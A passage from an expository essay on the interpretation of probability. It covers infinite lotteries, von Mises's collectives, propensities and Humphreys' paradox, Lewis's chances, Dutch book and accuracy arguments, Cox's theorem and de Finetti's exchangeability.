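In the shower case, the ratio between the probabilities of the landlord and Bob stays the same, and the probability that the singer is a tenant rises to 0.6. In the coin case, the ratio between the probabilities of heads and tails stays the same, so the new outcome's probability comes entirely from the lion's. If the ratio between heads and the lion had stayed the same instead, the probability of heads would have fallen to 0.4, which is wrong for a fair coin. The old probabilities were the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give both results.

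Mahtani thinks people often have attitudes to possibilities that have not consciously occurred to them. On your first visit to the flat, you would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant. If you had stayed there many times and nobody had ever mentioned one, you would be astonished. She argues that such attitudes help determine how the probabilities should change.

Roussos (2024) replies in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that a theory needs to treat the change in two stages. A person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends the old beliefs to the new set. Roussos thinks Mahtani's cases show that philosophers must work out the first stage before they can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second.

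The coin case also has a simpler explanation. The engraving has practically no effect on how a coin lands, so discovering a new design does not change the chance of heads under the conditions of the toss. No comparable fact about the flat fixes the probability that the singer is a tenant. Which ratios to keep therefore depends on how the outcomes come about, and this cannot be worked out from the old probabilities alone.

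### The infinite lottery

Sometimes people can describe every outcome and still cannot assign the probabilities that seem right. Suppose a machine picks one of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on without favouring any of them. If each number had the same probability above 0, say one in a million, two million of them would have a total probability of 2, which is above the maximum of 1. If each number had probability 0, countable additivity would give a total of 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0, although the machine is certain to pick a number. So no probability measure that satisfies all of Kolmogorov's axioms can give every number the same probability.

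The philosopher John Norton argues that some questions in cosmology have the same structure. According to the theory of eternal inflation, the rapid expansion of space always continues somewhere, and infinitely many "pocket universes" form within it, including ours. Suppose infinitely many of them resemble ours and infinitely many do not. If a cosmologist lists the two kinds alternately, the share of universes like ours approaches 1/2. If the cosmologist lists two of the other kind after each one like ours, the share approaches 1/3, even though both lists contain the same universes.

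Norton finds nothing in the physics that makes one order correct, so he concludes that we cannot assign a probability to a pocket universe resembling ours. He thinks a weaker logic of evidence applies here, one without probabilities, and that we cannot use it to make predictions that could count for or against eternal inflation.

The constants of our universe raise a similar problem. If a constant could have had any positive value, and nothing favours one range over another of the same length, then the ranges from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on are like the tickets in the infinite lottery.

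De Finetti dealt with the lottery by giving up countable additivity, a rule in which Kolmogorov himself saw little empirical meaning. With finite additivity alone, each number can have probability 0 while the whole list has probability 1. The even numbers can have probability 1/2 and the multiples of four 1/4. De Finetti also objected that countable additivity forces people to favour some numbers. Under that rule, some finite set of numbers must have at least 99 per cent of the probability, even if a person sees no reason to prefer those numbers to the infinitely many others.

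Norton replies that a truly fair lottery violates even finite additivity. If the lottery is fair, renumbering the tickets should not change the chance of any set of tickets. Dividing the ticket numbers by four sorts them into four infinite sets, one for each remainder. Renumbering can turn any of these sets into any other, so they must all have the same chance, x. Another renumbering can turn the multiples of four into the even numbers, so the even numbers also have chance x. But the even numbers consist of two of the four sets, so finite additivity requires x = 2x, and x must be 0. The four sets together would then have probability 0 instead of 1.

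The best defense of de Finetti is that fairness does not require so much. If every ticket has probability 0, exchanging any finite number of tickets leaves every probability the same. Only renumberings that move infinitely many tickets can change a probability, and fairness between individual tickets arguably does not cover those.

This response allows the lottery to have probabilities but does not determine them. Under finite additivity, the even numbers can have a probability of 1/2, but they can also have a probability of 1/3. A person can choose 1/2 based on the usual order of the numbers. Pocket universes have no agreed order, so cosmologists would need a further physical principle to supply one. De Finetti's theory therefore allows cosmologists to have credences about pocket universes but gives them no reason to agree on them.

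Finite additivity also has an odd consequence. Suppose two people each draw a ticket from separate infinite lotteries. Whatever number the first person draws, only finitely many numbers are less than or equal to it, so the second person's number is larger with probability 1. The second person can reason in the same way. Each therefore knows, before looking at their own ticket, that once they look they will be certain the other person has the higher number. De Finetti accepted consequences of this kind.

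### Incompatible quantum measurements

Quantum physics poses a different problem for a fixed sample space. Physicists can repeat the experiments and get stable frequencies, but they cannot make some measurements together.

For example, physicists can prepare pairs of photons so that, when both meet polarising filters at the same angle, either both pass or neither does. If the filters are at two different angles chosen from 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the photons behave alike only 1/4 of the time. Each photon meets only one filter, so no experiment tests a pair at all three angles.

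Suppose that each outcome in a single sample space nevertheless specified an answer, "pass" or "blocked", for each of the three angles. Since there are only two possible answers, at least two of the three must match in every outcome. The probabilities that each of the three pairs matches must then add up to at least 1. But the observed figures add up to only 3/4, so no probability measure on this sample space fits them.

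Requirements of this kind are now named after the physicist John Bell. Khrennikov (2014), in *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)*, credits the nineteenth-century logician George Boole with an early version. Boole did not assume that one probability model must cover every set of observations. In 1962 the Soviet mathematician N. N. Vorob'ev worked out the conditions under which separate models can come from a single one. According to Khrennikov, Soviet probabilists reacted very negatively to this work, and it was forgotten until 2005.

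Making probability relative to a complex of conditions removes the conflict with the axioms. Khrennikov stresses that, for Kolmogorov, each complex of conditions determines its own probability space. Filters at 0 and 60 degrees, at 60 and 120 degrees, and at 0 and 120 degrees are three different complexes of conditions. Each has its own sample space of four outcomes, and a probability of 1/4 for matching results satisfies the axioms in all three. The axioms require the three probabilities to add up to at least 1 only if they belong to the same space. Here they belong to different spaces, so their sum of 3/4 violates no axiom.

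This does not explain why photons behave as they do. A physicist can still use one larger sample space in which the choice of angles is part of the trial. If a die selects one of the three pairs of angles, there are twelve outcomes, each consisting of a pair of angles and two results. The figures of 1/4 are then conditional probabilities given the selected angles. Even the larger space has no event for what a photon would have done at an untested angle.

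## Can a single event have a physical chance of its own?

Each photon in these pairs has a probability of 1/2 of passing its filter, and long series of experiments confirm this. It seems natural to add that one particular photon had a chance of 1/2 on one particular occasion. Richard von Mises, whose views on applying probability Kolmogorov largely adopted, thought such a statement meaningless unless it is shorthand for a claim about a long series.

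### Von Mises's collectives

Von Mises made probability a property of a *collective*, an infinite series of trials in which the relative frequency of each outcome approaches a limit. The limit must also be the same in every infinite part of the series that a gambler could select by a rule that does not use a trial's result to decide whether to bet on it, so no betting system can succeed in the long run.

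In the alternating series HTHTHT…, the share of heads after n tosses differs from 1/2 by at most 1/(2n), so it converges to 1/2. But the frequency of heads among tosses that follow a tail is 1, so a gambler who bets on heads after every tail always wins. The series is therefore not a collective, and heads has no probability in it on von Mises's definition.

Suppose that 11 in every 1,000 insured men aged forty die within a year. Von Mises would call 0.011 the probability of death in that class, but he held that "probability of death" has no meaning for any one of these men, however much we know about his health. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, quotes a similar remark by von Mises about the probability of winning a battle. Von Mises compared it to the "work" an actor does in reciting a part, which physicists cannot calculate because they use "work" to mean something else.

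The comparison makes von Mises's denial less sweeping than it sounds. He denied that a general's confidence of victory is the kind of quantity his theory measures. He did not deny that generals can be more or less confident, just as physicists do not deny that actors make an effort.

### Probability as a property of repeatable systems

Few philosophers today defend von Mises's theory. One who does is Vervoort (2026), whose *A unified interpretation of probability* keeps the stable frequencies but drops the infinite series and the ban on betting systems. He assigns probability to a system together with its context. For a thrown die, these are the die, the hand that throws it and the table on which someone reads the result. In natural processes, the environment takes the place of the hand and the table.

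To find a probability, an experimenter repeats the experiment under the same conditions and checks whether the frequency of each outcome settles within a margin δ of a constant. If it does, that frequency is the outcome's probability, with precision δ; otherwise the outcome has no probability. The number of patients in a hospital ward on a given day varies unpredictably, but a new vaccine may change the frequencies while someone is still collecting the data. Vervoort calls figures from such data "quasi-probabilities".

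Stable frequencies can be hard to get even in a laboratory. Physicists have made oil droplets bounce across a vibrating bath of oil and counted how often a droplet passes through a given region. The frequencies are stable only when the vibration, the size of the droplet and the thickness of the oil lie within narrow ranges. Outside those ranges, the droplet moves erratically or sinks into the bath.

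An old puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand shows why the whole set-up matters. If someone draws a chord of a circle at random, what is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer depends on how the person draws it:

- If a spinner picks two points on the circumference, the chord is long enough when the second point falls in the third of the circle opposite the first, so the probability is 1/3.
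- If the person picks a point along a radius and draws the chord at right angles to it, the point must lie in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- If the person picks the chord's midpoint from anywhere in the circle, it must lie in an inner circle with a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Vervoort concludes that the question has no answer until someone specifies the procedure, and that it makes no sense to speak of the probability that a dictator will start a world war, because nobody can repeat the experiment. One may call the war likely, but he does not count this as probability in the scientific sense. He allows a probability for a coin that someone tosses once and then destroys, since others could repeat the toss with a similar coin. But this probability describes tosses of that kind, and the single toss has it only as one of them.

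### What would have happened in an infinite series?

Nobody can toss a coin infinitely often, so von Mises's followers usually say that a probability is the limit the frequency would have if the trials continued forever. In 2009 Alan Hájek published fifteen arguments against this view, which he called hypothetical frequentism.

Suppose someone tosses a coin once and it lands heads. If the toss is a matter of chance, a second toss could have gone either way, and Hájek argued that anyone who insists on saying how it would have landed has misunderstood chance. There is even less of a fact about how infinitely many further tosses would have landed. A fair coin could land heads every time. That series has probability 0, but so does every other particular infinite series. Hájek also found it odd that the probability that an actual coin lands heads should depend on what happens in a world where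 coins and the people who toss them last forever.

Vervoort replies that physicists constantly use statements about what would happen. Textbooks define an electric field by the force that would act on a small charge placed at a given point, and nobody thinks this makes electric fields suspect. But de Finetti had already identified a difference between the two cases. A theory of electricity predicts one definite force, and any mismatch comes from imperfect conditions, whereas probability theory itself allows a fair coin to produce any frequency of heads. Replacing the infinite series with a long one and a margin of error does not remove this difference, because the law of large numbers shows only that a larger error is improbable.

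Hájek's other well-known objection is that the frequency of an outcome can depend on the order in which the trials are counted. Suppose a passenger tosses a coin on a train that runs back and forth along a line. The first six tosses take place at kilometres 1, 3, 2, 5, 7 and 4, and land H, H, T, H, H and T. If the pattern continues forever, two-thirds of the tosses are heads when counted in order of time. But every odd kilometre has a head and every even kilometre has a tail, so half are heads when counted from west to east. Hájek asks why the order in time should count for more than the order in space.

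Vervoort answers that a frequency in his sense comes from an experimental series, which has an order in time. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, gives a more general reply. Reordering a finite series never changes its frequency, so the problem arises only for an infinite series, which nobody needs to believe in. As an ellipsoid two metres thick gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36 per metre. For a cylinder of the same thickness, the ratio approaches 2. Both shapes approach the same infinite cylinder, so the infinite cylinder has no single ratio, but 2.36 still describes a long ellipsoid very well. In the same way, a limiting frequency can describe a long finite series without being a fact about an infinite one. On this view, probabilities are approximate descriptions of actual frequencies, and a single event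 has no probability of its own.

### Typical frequencies

Hubert tries to rescue frequentism by starting from physics. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the initial state of the universe settles the result of every coin toss. Hubert argues that almost all the initial states that lead to long series of ordinary coin tosses produce a share of heads close to 1/2. He calls such behaviour *typical*, a term physicists use to explain why ice cubes melt in a warm room and never re-form. Almost none of the possible arrangements of the molecules would lead to a new ice cube.

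On Hubert's definition, an outcome has probability p if the process could in principle be repeated without end, the trials are uncorrelated, and the frequency approaches p in almost all possible universes. A universe in which a fair coin always lands heads is then possible but atypical. Hubert replies that the laws of physics determine how Hájek's second toss would have landed. But they do so only once someone has specified how the hand would have moved.

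The phrase "almost all" also requires a measure of how large a set of initial states is. Mathematically this is usually a probability measure, which looks circular. Hubert answers that he uses the measure only to tell enormous sets from tiny ones, so it doesn't matter whether a set has size 1/2 or 3/4. This is a good answer for infinite series, because many different measures assign size 0 to the same sets. But the measures can give different results for finite series, which are the only ones people observe. Hubert must also still assume that people may ignore the tiny sets, which is close to Cournot's principle.

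### Popper's propensities

Karl Popper defended a frequency interpretation for many years before he gave it up. In a 1959 paper he imagined a loaded die that lands on six in a quarter of its throws. Someone throws it in a very long series but substitutes a fair die for two or three of the throws. In a series of 10,000 throws, three throws can change the frequency by at most 0.0003, so the frequency of sixes is still about 1/4. Yet the probability of a six on each throw of the fair die is surely 1/6.

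A frequentist can reply that these throws belong in a different series, made up only of throws with a fair die. Popper thought this reply conceded his point, because the physical conditions that produce the throws place them in that series, even if nobody ever throws the fair die again. He therefore assigned the probability to the conditions. A *propensity* is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and stable frequencies are its effects.

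The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had suggested something similar decades earlier. Later supporters divided over what exactly a set-up tends to produce, a split that the philosopher Donald Gillies described in 2000:

- On a *long-run* theory, which Gillies prefers, repeatable conditions have a propensity to produce certain frequencies when someone repeats them many times.
- On a *single-case* theory, a particular set-up has a propensity to produce a particular outcome on this occasion.

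The single-case theory gives a probability to the election of a named candidate, but it has to take into account everything that could affect the result. David Miller, a former student of Popper's, takes a propensity to depend on the complete situation of the universe at the time. That situation will never recur, so no series of trials can measure the propensity. A long-run theory avoids this problem because it gives the election no probability.

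Vervoort regards the long-run theory as a frequency theory under another name. He has a point, because supporters usually explain a propensity of 1/6 as whatever produces a frequency of about 1/6. Popper replied that physicists also learn about forces from their effects and still regard them as real. But a force explains many different effects, while a propensity adds little to the frequencies unless one can say more about what it is.

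### Radioactive decay

The best candidate for a single-case chance is the decay of a radioactive atom. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so half of any large sample decays in that time and half of the remainder in the next eight days. The probability that one atom decays within t days is 1 − 2^(−t/8), which is about 8.3 per cent for a single day. Only one atom in 1,024 lasts for eighty days, but an atom that does still has an 8.3 per cent probability of decaying on the following day.

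Physicists know of nothing that distinguishes an undisturbed iodine-131 atom that is about to decay from one that will last another month. Nobody can therefore divide such atoms into groups with different decay rates, so the reference class problem hardly arises. This gives some reason to say that each atom has its own chance of decaying.

Vervoort disagrees because he sees no relevant difference between one atom and one die, since physicists learned the half-life by counting decays in large samples. But how people measure a quantity doesn't determine whether a single object has it. A shopkeeper can find the mass of a pin by weighing a thousand identical pins and dividing by a thousand, and each pin still has its own mass. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a better scale could weigh one pin, whereas observing one atom reveals only whether it has decayed.

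Someone who knew exactly how the die left the hand could predict the result, but according to the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, there is nothing comparable to know about the atom. In the version of the theory that Louis de Broglie and David Bohm developed, the atom does resemble the die, because particles always have exact positions that determine what happens. People see random results because they cannot know these positions precisely enough. Vervoort considers it an open question which understanding is right.

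### Humphreys' paradox

A propensity theory also has to fit Kolmogorov's axioms, and conditional probabilities make this difficult. Suppose machine A makes 600 items a day, of which 6 are faulty, and machine B makes 400, of which 8 are faulty. An inspector picks one of the 1,000 items at random. If A made it, the probability that it is faulty is 6/600, or 1 per cent. This probability is easy to read as a propensity, because the machine produces the fault.

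Bayes's theorem also gives the reverse probability:

P(A | faulty) = P(faulty | A) P(A) / P(faulty) = (0.01 × 0.6) / 0.014 = 6/14, or about 0.43.

The probability that a faulty item was made by machine A is easy to understand as a frequency, since A made 6 of the 14 faulty items. It also makes sense as the degree of belief of an inspector who has found a fault. But a faulty item has no tendency to have been made by machine A. One of the machines made it before anyone inspected it, and the fault did not help determine which one.

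The philosopher Paul Humphreys published this kind of objection in 1985. His later paper *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances* distinguishes three principles that people use to give such backward propensities a value. None of them agrees with Bayes's theorem when applied to the machines.

| Principle | Propensity for A to have made the item, given that it is faulty |
|---|---|
| Bayes's theorem | 0.43 |
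| Later events leave earlier propensities unchanged | 0.6 |
| Later events have no influence on earlier ones, so the propensity is zero | 0 |
| By the time of the later event, the earlier one has happened or it has not | 0 or 1 |

His original example used a source that may send a photon towards a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. Let the photon's propensity to reach the mirror be 0.8, and its propensity to pass through, if it gets there, be 0.5. A photon cannot pass through the mirror without reaching it, so Bayes's theorem gives a probability of (0.5 × 0.8)/0.4 = 1 that the photon reached the mirror, given that it passed through. But what happens at the mirror cannot change the source's earlier propensity to send the photon there, which is still 0.8 and so contradicts the value of 1.

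Miller and Christopher McCurdy reply that both numbers should be propensities of the initial set-up. The source and the mirror together have a propensity of 0.4 to produce a photon that reaches the mirror and passes through, and a propensity of 0.4 to produce one that passes through at all. The conditional propensity is their ratio, 1, and no influence has to travel back in time. Humphreys grants that this preserves the mathematics, but objects that the ratio no longer represents a tendency of one event to bring about another, which is what made conditional propensities attractive.

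Gillies answers differently. If the inspector picks one item every day and records only the faulty ones, A will have made about 43 per cent of the recorded items, and the whole set-up has a propensity to produce that frequency. This works, but Humphreys points out that it again makes the probability relative to a class of cases, which propensities were supposed to avoid.

### What the paradox means for the axioms

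Kolmogorov defined conditional probability as a ratio, so if two events both have probabilities above 0, each has a probability given the other. But causation runs only one way, as when a machine produces a fault. This paradox leaves two broad choices. One can use a notion of propensity that obeys the axioms but is not always causal, as Miller and Gillies do, or keep the causal notion and accept that propensities are not probabilities in Kolmogorov's sense.

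Humphreys makes the second choice and concludes that standard probability theory is not a universal theory of chance. *A critique of empiricist propensity theories* argues that a variant of the paradox refutes even Gillies's long-run version, because that version identifies propensities with probabilities. *Propensities and pragmatism* proposes returning to Peirce's view of a propensity as a disposition that shows itself in probabilities.

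Suárez, in *The Chances of Propensities*, develops a notation for this in which the set-up is a label on the probability function instead of an event inside it. Machine A then has a function P_A with P_A(faulty) = 0.01, and machine B has a function P_B with P_B(faulty) = 0.02. Bayes's theorem cannot reverse these probabilities, because a label has no probability. The same was true of Kolmogorov's own notation, P(A/S), in which the complex of conditions S is not an event in the sample space, so the probability of S given the event A is undefined.

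Others have changed the axioms. In 1955, the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi published a system that takes conditional probability as basic and allows some conditional probabilities to be undefined. According to Lyon, in *From Kolmogorov, to Popper, to Renyi*, this solves the paradox if no propensities run backwards in time. He adds that the paradox is a special case of a more general problem, which the new axioms do not remove.

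### Lewis's best system

The American philosopher David Lewis wanted to account for single-case chances without mysterious tendencies, and he began with how chances should guide belief. In 1980 he proposed the *Principal Principle*, which is roughly that your credence in an event should equal its chance if you know that chance. If you are certain that a coin has a 0.32 chance of landing heads, you should be 32 per cent confident that it will. The principle does not apply if you have what Lewis called inadmissible evidence, such as a reliable report of how the coin landed.

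Chances in Lewis's theory also change with time. Before the inspector's item exists, there may be some chance that machine A will make it. Once the item has been made, that chance is 0 or 1, and the inspector's 43 per cent is only a credence.

Lewis defined chances by comparing rival systems of laws that summarise everything that ever happens. A good system is simple and informative. If it includes chances, it should also fit the facts, which means giving a high probability to the actual course of events. The chances are the ones in the system that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit.

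Suppose that in the whole history of the world people toss 1,000 coins and 503 land heads. A list of all the results would be informative but very long. The rule "each toss independently has a chance of 1/2" is short, and it makes the actual series more than two billion times more probable than a rule with a chance of 0.4 does. A chance of 0.503 would make the series more probable still, but by less than 2 per cent, which hardly justifies a more complicated rule. So the chance can be exactly 1/2 although the frequency is not. Because the rule covers every coin, a coin tossed only once has a chance too.

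Lewis's theory conflicts with his own Principal Principle. If the chance of heads is 1/2, there is some small chance that every future toss will land heads. If that happened, the best system for the whole history might contain a different chance. Anyone who is certain that the chance is 1/2 can therefore give that future a credence of 0, but the Principal Principle requires a credence slightly above 0. Lewis eventually accepted a modified version of the principle to deal with this conflict.

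### Chance in a deterministic world

Lewis denied that chances between 0 and 1 can exist if the world is deterministic. The past and the laws would then settle whether a coin lands heads, and Lewis counted both as admissible evidence. A person who knew them would have to be certain of the result, so the chance would have to be 0 or 1.

Other philosophers have tried to locate chance in the physics of the toss. A coin that spins at 20 turns a second for half a second makes 10 full turns and lands with the same side up as at the start. At 21 turns a second, it makes 10.5 turns and lands the other way up. The speeds that give heads therefore alternate with those that give tails, in narrow bands of nearly equal width. The speeds of people's tosses vary by much more than the width of a band, so almost any smooth spread of speeds gives heads about half the time. This explains why different people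 get the same frequency of heads from ordinary coins, but it doesn't make the result of a single toss uncertain in itself, since each toss has only one speed.

David Albert and Barry Loewer extend Lewis's approach to the entire universe. As Hubert describes it, their best system consists of deterministic laws, a statement about the universe's orderly initial state, and a probability distribution over the exact arrangements of particles that such a state allows. Together these give a probability to every statement about the physical world. For example, they would have given a probability to France retaining the football World Cup in 2022, when it lost the final on penalties.

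Hubert asks what such a number means. Suppose the system gives one coin a 0.4 chance of heads and another 0.6, and someone tosses each coin once and destroys it. A gambler can use the Principal Principle to decide how to bet, but it remains unclear what the numbers mean as descriptions of the coins. Albert and Loewer can point to the weighted share of possible arrangements that lead to heads, which is a physical fact. That share depends on which facts one holds fixed. The chance is 0 or 1 given the exact arrangement of the particles, but it may be 0.4 given only what people can see of the coin and the hand.

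Physicists can estimate the share for coins. Nobody can do this for an election, because the calculation would have to follow every voter's particles from the beginning of the universe. Even if Albert and Loewer are right that the election has a chance, a forecaster who gives a candidate 70 per cent has not calculated that chance. Hubert thinks that such single-case probabilities may be only degrees of belief.

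## Can a degree of belief be the probability of a single event?

In the 1920s and 1930s, Bruno de Finetti and the British philosopher Frank Ramsey independently developed a theory of probability as degree of belief. Ramsey accepted that physicists might use the word in another sense. De Finetti rejected any other sense and wrote that probability does not exist, meaning that the world contains no such quantity to measure. On his view, two people can assign different probabilities to the same election result without either having made a measurement error.

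If probability is a degree of belief, a unique event poses no special difficulty. People can be more or less sure that a candidate will win, or that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone when he shot President Kennedy. De Finetti reserved the word "event" for a single case, so he counted ten tosses of a coin as ten events, not ten trials of one event. He still had to explain why frequencies should influence anyone's degrees of belief.

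Ramsey measured credences by the risks people are willing to take. In the lecture *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, UK Supreme Court judge Leggatt (2023) gives the example of a fan who will risk £4 to win £6 if Manchester City wins the league. If the fan's credence is p, the expected gain is 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4, so a fan who accepts the bet has a credence of at least 0.4.

Ramsey knew that some people dislike gambling and that an extra pound matters more to the poor, so he preferred to measure belief by choices between goods of any kind rather than bets for money. He first worked out how much a person values each good. Suppose someone values three prizes at 10, 4 and 0, and is indifferent between getting the middle prize for certain and a gamble that yields the best prize if it rains and the worst if it does not. If p is the person's degree of belief that it will rain, the gamble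 is worth 10p. This must equal 4, so p is 0.4.

### The Dutch book argument

Ramsey and de Finetti needed a reason why credences should obey Kolmogorov's axioms. Their best-known argument treats a credence as a fair price. Suppose one ticket pays 1 unit if it rains tomorrow and another pays 1 unit if it does not. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in each outcome should be willing to sell each ticket for 0.4. They collect 0.8, but exactly one ticket wins, so they pay out 1 and lose 0.2 for certain. With credences of 0.6, they would buy both tickets for 1.2, collect 1 and again lose 0.2.

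Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and they call credences *coherent* if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. The same method works for any two mutually exclusive events. A ticket on "A or B" pays exactly what separate tickets on A and B pay together. If someone's price for it differs from the sum of their prices for the separate tickets, an opponent can guarantee them a loss by buying whichever is cheaper, the single ticket or the pair, and selling them the other.

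Conversely, if the prices satisfy the finite axioms, every bet at those prices has an expected gain of 0, and so does any finite combination of bets. A combination that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no Dutch book is possible.

The argument also covers conditional probability, which Kolmogorov introduced as a definition. A conditional bet is one that both sides call off if the condition fails. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.5, and gives "rain, and the match is cancelled" 0.3. By Kolmogorov's definition, the probability of cancellation given rain is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If this person would pay 0.7 for a bet that returns 1 if the match is cancelled and is called off if it stays dry, an opponent can arrange three bets that together guarantee them a loss.

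| The person's bets | Rain, match cancelled | Rain, match played | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional bet on cancellation for 0.7 | +0.30 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Sells a ticket on "rain and cancelled" for 0.3 | −0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Buys 0.7 of a ticket on rain for 0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Only a price of 0.6 avoids the loss. The calculation does not depend on rain causing the cancellation, so Humphreys' paradox does not arise for credences.

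The betting argument establishes only finite additivity if people accept finitely many bets at a time. In the infinite lottery, someone who assigns each number probability 0 will give away any ticket. If they have to give away all the tickets at once, they are certain to pay out 1. Avoiding this loss requires countable additivity, which rules out assigning every number probability 0. De Finetti saw no reason to require anyone to accept infinitely many bets at once.

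### Does anyone have to take the bets?

Stark objects that people are not obliged to bet on every possible outcome, so someone with incoherent credences can decline. Ramsey's partial answer was that people bet all their lives. For instance, whenever they go to a station, they stake their time on a train's running. But going to the station shows only that a traveller's credence is high enough to make the trip worthwhile, not that it is 0.93.

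Many Bayesians, as supporters of the belief interpretation call themselves, reply that the bets only reveal an inconsistency. The rain ticket and the no-rain ticket are worth 1 together, but someone who prices them separately at 0.4 each values the pair at 0.8. Valuing the same thing in two ways would be a mistake even if no bookmaker existed.

This reply assumes that the value of two bets together is the sum of their separate values. In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss describes a method of valuing bets that drops this assumption. It starts with the lowest possible payoff and adds each step up to a higher payoff, multiplied by the credence that the payoff will be at least that high. With credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, a rain ticket is worth 0 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 to a buyer. A seller will end up with either −1 or 0, and values that prospect at −1 + 1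 × 0.4 = −0.6, so they will ask for 0.6. They will then ask for another 0.4 for the no-rain ticket, because selling both means paying out 1 for certain. They collect 1 in total, so they lose nothing.

People who follow this method can avoid every Dutch book as long as they give the impossible event credence 0 and the certain event credence 1, and never give an event a higher credence than they give any event that includes it. Pruss does not recommend such credences, but the example shows that the Dutch book argument depends heavily on requiring a person to have one price for both buying and selling a bet. Some philosophers drop that requirement and represent a credence by a range.

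### Accuracy instead of money

In 1998 the American philosopher James Joyce developed a different argument, which involves no bets. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. One measure of error, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances of the credences from these values. Someone with credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain has a total error of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have an error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in both cases. The first person could therefore have known in advance that the second pair of credences would be more accurate.

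De Finetti had already proved that every incoherent set of credences has this defect under the Brier score. Later authors extended the result to many other scores. According to Pruss, the British philosopher Richard Pettigrew announced a version that did not require the total error to be a sum of separate errors, one for each event. Pettigrew's proof contained a mistake, but others have since found correct proofs.

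These versions still make three assumptions. The sample space is finite, so the argument gives only finite additivity. The score must be continuous, so that small changes in probabilities produce only small changes in the score. It must also be *strictly proper*, which means that anyone whose credences obey the axioms expects a worse score from any others.

The result depends on how error is measured. If it is measured by plain distance from the truth instead of squared distance, credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain have an error of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, whether or not it rains. Credences of x and 1 − x have an error of 2(1 − x) if it rains and 2x if it does not. These two errors average 1, so they cannot both be below 1, and no coherent credences have a smaller error than the incoherent ones in both cases. Joyce and Pettigrew reject plain distance because it is not proper. Under this measure,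 someone who is 70 per cent sure of rain would expect the smallest error from claiming to be certain of it.

John Norton, whose argument about infinite lotteries appeared earlier, objects that strict propriety favours one side from the start, because it ensures only that credences obeying the axioms expect no improvement from switching. Pruss adds that a person who thinks some incoherent credences are reasonable will want a score that ensures the same for those credences. But under the scores in the accuracy argument, every incoherent set of credences does worse than some coherent set in all circumstances. The person can therefore reject these scores for the same reason that the probabilist gives for propriety. Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments provide some evidence for the axioms, but not much. A probabilist can answer that both sides accept coherent credences as reasonable, while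 only one side accepts any incoherent ones. That does not oblige the side that accepts them to use a score that counts against its own view.

### Cox's theorem

The American physicist Richard Cox published a third argument in 1946, based on assumptions about plausibility rather than on bets or errors. He assumed that the plausibility of a claim, given what someone knows, is a single real number. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A supposing B is true. Finally, he assumed that these dependencies are smooth and that equivalent claims always have the same plausibility.

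Now take three claims. One can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first, and the results must agree. If F is the function that combines two plausibilities, this means that

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Multiplication has this property. Cox showed that, under his assumptions, F must be multiplication once the plausibilities are converted to a suitable scale, which can be chosen so that the plausibilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. This implies finite additivity but not countable additivity, because Cox combined only finitely many claims.

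Because of the conversion, Cox's theorem does not show that someone who gives rain and no rain 0.4 each has made an error. They may be using an unusual scale on which 0.4 stands for one half. The original proof also has a gap, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 by constructing a counterexample with a finite sample space. Mathematicians can close the gap by assuming so many claims that their plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every number in the range. A model of a single election has far too few claims for this, unless the forecaster adds further events, such as long series of coin tosses.

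### Exchangeability

If all probabilities are degrees of belief, it is unclear what a statistician means by saying that a coin has an unknown probability of heads, because people usually know roughly what they believe. De Finetti answered with a theorem about series of events whose order a person considers irrelevant.

Take an operation that either succeeds or fails. A surgeon's credences about a series of patients are *exchangeable* if any two sequences of results with the same number of successes have the same probability. Success, success, failure must be as probable as failure, success, success. Write xᵢ = 1 if patient i's operation succeeds and xᵢ = 0 if it fails. De Finetti proved that if the surgeon would judge the series exchangeable however long it continued, the probability of any particular sequence of n results with k successes is

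P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

θ runs over the numbers from 0 to 1, and μ is a probability distribution over those numbers. If the operations are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, the probability of the sequence is θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The integral averages this over all values of θ. So the surgeon's credences are the same as those of someone who believes in a constant but unknown chance of success and has opinions about its size. De Finetti could do without the chance itself by reading θ as the frequency of successes in a very long series, and μ as the surgeon's credences about that frequency.

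Suppose that μ is uniform, so that ranges of θ of equal length are equally probable, and that seven of the first ten operations succeed. The probability of the observed sequence is

∫₀¹ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 7! × 3! / 11! = 1/1,320.

The probability of the same sequence followed by another success is 8! × 3! / 12! = 1/1,980. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 1,320/1,980 = 8/12, or about 67 per cent, as the probability that the next operation succeeds. In general, after k successes in n cases, the probability that the next case is a success is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

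The result depends on μ. The table compares this surgeon with a second one, who starts as if they had already seen 49 successes and 49 failures.

| Successes so far | First surgeon: next operation succeeds | Second surgeon: next operation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None, no operations yet | 50% | 50% |
| 7 of 10 | 67% | 52% |
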